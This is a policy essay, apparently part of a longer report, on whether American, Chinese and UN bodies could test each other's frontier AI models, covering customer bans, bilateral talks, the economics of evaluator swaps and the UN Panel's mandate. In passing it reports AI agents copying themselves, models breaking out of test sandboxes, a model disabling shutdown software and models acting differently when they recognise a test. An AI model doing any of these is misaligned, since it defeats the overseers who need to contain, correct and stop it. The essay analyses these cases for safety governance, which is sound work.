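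Even a good evaluation result might not help a Chinese company much. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee argue that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This is equally true of American models, but Chinese companies have more reason to fear that Washington will hold it against them.

It is more reasonable to distrust how CAISI's results are used than to distrust the results themselves. CAISI said that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world and seemed more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. An office producing only propaganda would have left out the favorable findings. Anyone with enough computing power can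 also download the weights and repeat the public tests, though not the private ones.

A Chinese developer might find some American proposals easier to accept. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests that all models, American and Chinese, could have to pass the same tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control before they reach the American market. A company such as Moonshot would then have a reason to accept early testing, because passing would let it sell to American customers. It would still have to trust the American government to honour a pass, and the Chinese government would have to let it take the tests.

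## Whether American and Chinese companies would admit each other's evaluators

There is no public record of an American developer opening an unreleased model to a Chinese government evaluator, or of a Chinese developer opening one to CAISI. The leading American companies will not even sell their ordinary products to most Chinese organisations.

### Bans on Chinese customers

OpenAI does not list mainland China among the places it serves. In June 2024 it warned developers there that it would block their traffic from 9 July, but Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to some business customers in China through its Azure cloud service.

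Anthropic already barred users in China, but Chinese companies could get round the ban by signing up through subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a country it doesn't serve. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such organisations to share data with the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help China's military or to train competing models.

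An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. No American law specifically required the ban, so it is good evidence of what Anthropic itself wants. The company may also have hoped for goodwill in Washington, but the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk five months later.

China also keeps American models out. Its internet filters block ChatGPT, and a foreign company would have to complete the same registration as a Chinese one before offering the public a chatbot there.

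These rules apply to customers, and a company could make an exception for an evaluator. But a Beijing institute that wanted to test Claude without its safeguards would be asking for far more than the ordinary product, which Anthropic refuses to sell even to a Chinese retailer's Singapore branch.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers have nevertheless tested American models. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told agents built on two open-weight models to copy themselves. The agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did so in 90%. The result is less alarming than the title suggests, because copying files on a machine an agent can already use is much easier than escaping from a guarded server.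 The team didn't need Meta's approval because Llama's weights were available to download, just as CAISI doesn't need Moonshot's approval to test its open-weight models.

Closed models are harder for laboratories in China to reach, but they can query them through a partner abroad, a cloud reseller or an account that hides its location. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory included some closed American models in its assessment, and reported in July 2025 that no recent frontier model had crossed the laboratory's red lines. Papers usually name the version of the model but give little detail about the account used to query it.

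A tester who uses a disguised account gets the ordinary product at best. The developer may close the account before the test is finished, because a long series of probing questions from a hidden Chinese user looks like distillation. It may also quietly give the account worse answers, as the American agencies advise for suspected distillers, and the tester would then underestimate the model.

Testers in each country can freely study the other's open-weight models. Most of the best American models are closed, while many of the best Chinese ones are open, so the present arrangement is much better for the United States than for China.

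### The official talks

American and Chinese officials first met specifically to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit two years later. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported, from an interview with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that the two sides would draw up a protocol of best practices for keeping powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. Bessent also said that keeping America's lead over China was "of utmost importance".

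Bessent made a more specific proposal in Manhattan on 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. The two governments would alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026)). Officials also discussed AI more generally at that month's trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

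At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin published on 26 September. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for an alert, or what an alert would contain. The terms both governments announced did not mention testing models or giving anyone access to them.

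On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the relevant department, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Testing finally came up in Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November, when he said the Americans expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This would let each side learn how the other tests models, but Bessent did not suggest that either side would test the other's models.

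It is unclear how much of this took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for more coordination against AI's safety risks but does not mention testing. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent later announced an AI agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions.

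Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate November session of the dialogue. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due and noted that no one had publicly said who would staff the incident channel. The officials may have met without announcing it, or the session may have been delayed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

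Discussing these negotiations after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said that the American laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). An American developer that heard this would not expect its government to be pleased if it invited a Chinese institute to test its next model.

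### Sharing methods, results or models

Experts who favour cooperation mostly propose much less than exchanging evaluators. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on testing for loss of control and on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He also mentioned the problem of building a sandbox that a model can't escape. Kyle Chan of Brookings wanted to start with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)).

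These subjects are well chosen because both countries have the same problem. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of their test environments this summer, and Fangcun found a DeepSeek model disabling shutdown software. Americans would also be safer if a Chinese laboratory learned to build a better sandbox.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses each area of research by how far cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side opportunities to do harm. It concludes that two areas look suitable for cooperation: shared protocols, and methods for verifying what others say about their AI systems.

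Applied to evaluations, the same considerations give quite different answers for methods, results and models.

Test methods are usually the safest thing to share. A description of how to build a sandbox, for example, contains nothing about any particular model. The exceptions are techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities and test questions about weapons. A developer could also use those techniques to improve its products.

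If one side shares evaluation results, the other learns what the model can do and where it is weak. A detailed report on a jailbreak is close to a set of instructions for repeating it. Results are also easy to falsify, and a government could not check a reassuring score from the other side without access to the model.

Giving a rival access to a model lets it check the model, but also creates risks of theft, distillation and misuse, which grow with the depth of access.

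Scientists from both countries have also asked for work on verification. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Venice in September 2024, Chinese and Western researchers called for methods that would let states check developers' safety claims, and possibly those of other states. The signatories included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. They have influence with their governments but no frontier models to open to evaluators.

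The same is true of most of the people behind *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Such tools would probably have to include ways for each country to confirm that the other had slowed down, since a company that paused alone would fall behind. One way could be to test a rival's models for their ability to do AI research.

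The letter shows that many people inside the companies want international cooperation, but not that their employers would open a model to Chinese officials. When Dario Amodei announced a slowdown at Anthropic in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. That month, OpenAI asked governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing threats and vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). That request would be compatible with an incident channel to Beijing, but letting Beijing test the models would go much further.

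James Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not a good model for this because the American and Chinese governments see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations need. He preferred standards and guidelines. He is probably right about the next year or two, though exchanging test results would be one way to get the missing data.

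### The case against a swap

The main argument against trading access is that American testers can already download many of the best Chinese models, so the United States would be opening American models in exchange for access it mostly already has.

Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough test of an unreleased model is worth 100 points to a rival government. If CAISI can get 80 of those points by downloading a Chinese model's weights after release, a swap adds only 20. A Chinese institute that has to question Claude through a disguised account might get 30, so the same swap adds 70. Because the US government would gain less, it would have good reason to ask for something else as well.

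But the 80 points depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best models. Alibaba's largest Qwen models and ByteDance's flagship Doubao models are already closed. If CAISI could get only 40 points from questioning a closed model, a swap would add 60 points, nearly as much as Beijing would gain. The argument therefore works for DeepSeek and Moonshot today but is rather weak for Alibaba.

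Washington also has more reason to want early warning of what Chinese companies are developing as their models catch up with America's. China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores in early October, compared with 15% earlier in the year. Public benchmarks may overstate Chinese models' abilities, though, as CAISI's private tests of DeepSeek V4 suggested.

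Early warning matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release. If CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 a month before its release, it could have told American companies which software to patch. That would have helped even if Z.ai had ignored any advice about safeguards.

Early access to an open-weight model also lets a tester check later whether the developer released the same model it had submitted. CAISI could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested and compare it with the fingerprint of the published version. A mismatch might only mean that the developer had made a last-minute improvement, but CAISI would know to test again. A Chinese institute testing a closed American model could not make this comparison.

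Talking to Chinese testers could be useful in itself. Former American officials argue that US-China AI talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Working with Chinese engineers on a test would presumably do the same, although China would gain insight into the United States too.

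Supporters of a swap can also argue that it would set a useful precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites, in Nevada and Kazakhstan, to compare ways of estimating the size of a blast. Two years later the governments agreed on verification rules for a treaty they had signed in 1974 but not yet ratified. A joint AI test could similarly show that the two sides can examine something sensitive without disaster. However, an evaluator with deep enough access could steal the model, a risk that has no equivalent in measuring a nuclear explosion.

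The companies would bear most of the risk, while their governments would get most of the information. Under the invented figures used earlier, a company that admits a rival state's evaluator gains $20 million and loses $105 million, a net loss of $85 million, even if its home government has no objection. The US government might think seeing Alibaba's next model is well worth $85 million, but Anthropic would have no reason to bear that loss. The government would have to compensate the company, order it to take part, or make a leak much less likely.

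A Chinese company that is about to publish its weights risks much less by admitting foreign evaluators. The easiest deal might therefore be an unequal one, in which Moonshot lets CAISI test a model a few weeks before release and gets something other than access to Claude in return. It might want the full test results or an easier route into the American market. Beijing could find this hard to accept because it would look like one-way inspection. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that cooperation should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

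### Steps from easiest to hardest

A direct swap is the last of several possible steps. The table ranks them by how much each side would have to reveal.

| Step | What the other side gets | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common test methods | descriptions of tests | researchers share methods publicly; governments said they would discuss them |
| Exchange of results | scores and incident reports | both countries publish some results; incident channel agreed, no known use |
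| Own models, shared protocol | comparable results for unreleased models | no known case |
| Neutral testers | a report from someone neither side controls | released models only |
| Direct access | use of the model | no known case before release |

The first two steps have begun mainly because researchers don't need permission to publish. A Chinese team can read CAISI's description of its methods, and CAISI can read the Shanghai laboratory's assessment. The governments could also share details that neither side publishes, such as how a model got out of its sandbox, and the incident channel would be a natural way to do so. American companies would first have to tell the US government what had gone wrong and agree to let it tell the Chinese government.

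With a shared protocol, OpenAI and Alibaba might each run the same hacking tests before a release and report the scores to both governments, without handing over their models. But each company would be testing its own model, and a bad score might delay a launch or encourage a rival. The closest existing arrangement, the commitments that American companies and Z.ai signed in Seoul in 2024, lets each company write its own safety framework and choose its own tests.

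A neutral tester would make the scores more believable. Neo Research in Singapore has measured how often Chinese and American models recognise that they are being tested, but only in models that were already public. Testing unreleased models would be riskier, because a laboratory that held the next Claude and the next Qwen would be one of the most attractive targets for espionage in the world. Secure hardware would ease concerns about spying only if China trusted American chips. Singapore's government institute also belongs to the international network that includes the United States and excludes China, so Beijing might not consider it neutral.

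These steps can happen in a different order. Neutral testers began testing released models before any two governments had agreed on a protocol, because they didn't need anyone's approval. For unreleased models, every step after the exchange of methods requires a company's cooperation and probably its government's consent. For part of this autumn, the US government asked American companies to keep new models from British testers until its own testers had finished, and a Chinese team would have to wait much longer.

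## United Nations bodies and other worldwide organisations

The United Nations has no body that tests AI models. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which writes reports, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which holds meetings. A UN tester could examine American and Chinese models on the same terms, which neither country's institute can do at present.

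### What the two bodies may do

The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The first 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer.

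The Panel must publish one report a year and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. The reports have to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. It works by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and it must leave out military AI. Excluding military AI would be awkward for a tester, because the abilities that worry governments most, such as hacking, also have military uses.

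The resolution does not mention testing models and gives the Panel no right to demand anything from a company. Members may consult outside experts informally, so they could ask a developer for information, and the developer could choose to provide it. But running its own tests would stretch the Panel's mandate and cost money it doesn't have. The Assembly told the UN Secretariat to support the Panel from existing resources, supplemented by donations. The donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

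The Global Dialogue has even less to do with testing. For up to two days a year, governments, companies and others discuss AI policy, and the co-chairs write a summary. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second will be in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs will also try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. At a review in the session that begins in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies.

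The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue's first two sessions produce a "Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework". The first session seems to have fallen far short of that. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants in a later expert discussion found the session abstract. Before the session, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments, which would have to give a UN tester its powers, put building up their own AI capacity first.

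### The Panel's first report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In describing its work, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) mentions a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings, but no tests of its own. The report's 386 references include academic papers, benchmark scores and the companies' own documents. It several times cites *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), an earlier review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that review, also co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

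The report's discussion of Claude Mythos Preview shows what this method can do. The Panel describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in the operating system OpenBSD. It also reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after it began using advanced models. The Panel cites an announcement by Anthropic and an article by Mozilla's engineers. Mozilla had to repair the bugs, so its figures are good evidence that the model can find real ones. But the Panel could not independently measure how dangerous the model would be if an attacker used it.

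The report also went out of date quickly. It gives 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of reasoning across many subjects. By November, Anthropic had reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. An annual report can inform a treaty or a national strategy, but it comes too late to influence most releases.

The Panel says government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share", so assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill. It compares this unfavourably with the testing of medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess to a common standard.

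The Panel cannot make formal recommendations, but the report points towards several changes. Outsiders could check detectors that read a closed model's internal activations for signs of dishonesty, but only if "trusted evaluation organizations get deeper access". The Panel also wants developers to give national statistical offices data on how people use AI, with privacy protections, so that the offices can measure its effect on jobs and productivity. It calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. The report does not ask for the UN itself to test models.

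At the launch, hours after Washington had lifted its ban on Fable 5, an Al Jazeera reporter asked the co-chairs why the Panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before release, according to a United Nations transcript. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role and would politicise its science. Ressa later called for "independent measurement access" for official statisticians and independent evaluators, which is close to a recommendation, though again not one for a UN laboratory.

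### What companies have said and done

Neither the Panel's report nor the press conference mentions any developer giving, offering or refusing the Panel an unreleased model. The Panel has no mandate to test models, so it may never have asked for one. When a Canadian reporter asked whether technology companies and governments were willing to work with the Panel or even listen to it, the co-chairs did not name any willing company.

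Companies have been more willing to join discussions. In July 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic, James Manyika of Google and Brad Smith of Microsoft joined the AI for Good Global Commission, set up by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU. The commission has about 44 members, including several heads of state, and its priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Joining takes some of an executive's time and brings the company into contact with heads of state whose governments may buy its products, but it doesn't commit the company to any testing.

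Two industry statements to the Global Dialogue have the same limits. AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) promises investment and partnership and asks governments for better infrastructure, data and skills. It does not discuss access to models for testing. CCIA (2026), an American trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wants voluntary, industry-led standards and a Dialogue that complements existing international efforts without duplicating them. A company could use the argument against duplication to turn down a UN test if CAISI or AISI had already done one.

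These statements support dialogue, but they are not consent to testing. They are also weak evidence of what any one developer would do, because an association has to use wording that all its members can accept.

### Why a company might refuse

The Panel has two members from the United States, two from China, and one each from Russia and Iran. They have promised not to take instructions from any government. Ukraine still abstained when the Assembly appointed them, because it believed the Russian member had close links with state institutions, including a state-owned bank. One biased member can do only limited damage to a scientific report, since 39 others have to be persuaded, but if the members were testing an unreleased model, one disloyal member could be enough to leak it.

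The risk of a leak grows with the number of countries involved, even if all of them are friendly. In the earlier invented example, an ally's evaluator has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak that costs the company $2 billion. If a UN team includes officials from *n* countries, each with the same independent chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Testing is worth $20 million to the company and delay costs it $5 million, so it can accept an expected loss from leaks of up to $15 million. The expected loss is about $14 million with seven countries, $16 million with eight and $78 million with 40, so the company would admit a team from at most seven countries. The UN could reduce this risk by giving the work to a small permanent staff, but member countries would then argue over who got the jobs.

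Sharing the test results could also be a problem. The Secretary-General said that the Panel's report was going to every government, as the UN's members expect from a body that belongs to them all. If a UN tester found that a new model could break into widely used banking software, some of those governments might exploit the flaw before the banks could fix it. AISI can report such a finding to the developer first.

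Worldwide organisations can keep secrets, however. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps much of what its nuclear inspectors learn confidential, even from other member states, and a country can reject individual inspectors. A UN body that tests AI models could adopt both rules. But countries accepted nuclear inspections by treaty, and no treaty obliges the United States or China to let the UN inspect an AI model.

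The UN also has little to bargain with. It cannot fine a company, as the European Commission can, or shut it out of a market. AISI can't compel developers either, but it gives them expert testing in return for access. The Panel can offer only the attention of 40 experts, whose fields include medicine, economics and philosophy as well as computer science. A UN test is therefore less useful to a developer than a British one, as well as riskier.

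### The case for a UN role

The best argument for the UN is that most countries have no evaluator of their own. The ten members of the international network cover 35 countries, counting all 27 EU states, which leaves out 158 UN members. Some of these have their own testing bodies, but many have to rely on what American companies, CAISI or AISI choose to publish. The government of Bangladesh or Bolivia might reasonably have more trust in a body whose members it helped to appoint. Ressa thinks the Panel's report is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it avoids recommending policy.

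An organisation's worldwide reach can also improve the testing. The Panel says that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local crimes, such as frauds that use East African mobile-money services. The first Global Dialogue drew representatives of more than 170 countries, according to the EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. An organisation with those contacts could find testers for languages in which AISI and CAISI have none.

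Such tests need only the ordinary product, so a company would risk very little by cooperating. It might learn that its model gives dangerous instructions in Amharic that it refuses to give in English. A developer that wanted to show goodwill towards the UN could start by giving testers free use of a released model and promising to respond to whatever they found.

For unreleased models, the UN could rely on national institutes' results. If AISI had already tested a model, it could pass its findings to the Panel without the developer giving anyone further access. This would fit the Panel's mandate to analyse existing research, and the Panel could also contribute by comparing tests from different countries. If CAISI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reached the same conclusion about a model, for instance, the agreement of two rivals would be more convincing than either result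 alone.

The drawback is that the UN would know only what the institutes passed on. It could not repeat a test that looked wrong, and the institutes would probably need the developer's permission to share confidential results. The American government could also object.

### The American position

US opposition to the UN's work on AI has hardened since 2025. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States did not force a vote, although it forced one on another resolution at the same meeting and was the only country to vote against it. In September, the United States publicly opposed international oversight of AI at a Security Council debate, the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue.

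When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a vote and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Eight days later, at a summit in New Delhi, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

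In practice, the US rejection has been partial. Two Americans sit on the Panel, though in a personal capacity, and the White House sent an adviser to the Geneva session to speak about AI adoption and economic growth. The State Department says it supports work on AI among "like-minded nations", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, and CAISI belongs to a network of such nations.

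The American statements and the AI Action Plan are directed mainly at rules and authority. A voluntary UN test would not give the UN authority over anyone, so an American company could argue that it was consistent with its government's policy. But taking the test would still be risky. The White House asked developers to make even British testers wait, and a UN team would include nationals of the states that the American delegate had in mind. On the earlier figures, the risk of a penalty at home would far outweigh the value of the test, however well the UN kept the company's secrets.

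### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China supports the UN's role, but mainly as a way of spreading AI to poorer countries. In the February debate, its representative urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". In Geneva, its ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke on "Bridging AI Divides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). The UN's summary of the February debate does not mention China calling for the Panel to test models. This form of support builds goodwill for China among developing countries without requiring anything of Alibaba or DeepSeek.

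China is also setting up its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and Xi promoted at that year's Asia-Pacific summit. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish it, and the city is its likely headquarters. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which need not involve any testing. Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an alternative set of institutions for governing AI.

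If the new organisation did start testing models, an American developer would probably treat it much like a Chinese state institute, because it would be based in China. Opening a model to it could cause as much trouble in Washington as a UN test would, with less of the UN's legitimacy. For a Chinese developer, the main obstacle to admitting foreign evaluators is the fear of official disapproval. That fear would largely disappear, because the Chinese government created the project and would presumably be pleased to see it succeed.

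There is little sign so far that Chinese companies have offered either organisation more than they publish. Tanner and colleagues mention no such offer in their account of the summer's meetings. The closest step was an initiative that CAICT, the Chinese state institute, launched at the ITU's summit in July. It calls on organisations around the world to pool their evaluation skills and benchmarks, which would help other countries test models but does not include access to unreleased ones.

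Moonshot and DeepSeek would give up little by offering UN testers access to their models before release, since they publish their weights anyway. With a few weeks' early access, the testers could warn every member state about a model's new hacking abilities before anyone could download it. Beijing could encourage one of the companies to make this offer if it wanted to show that its support for the UN extended to safety testing.
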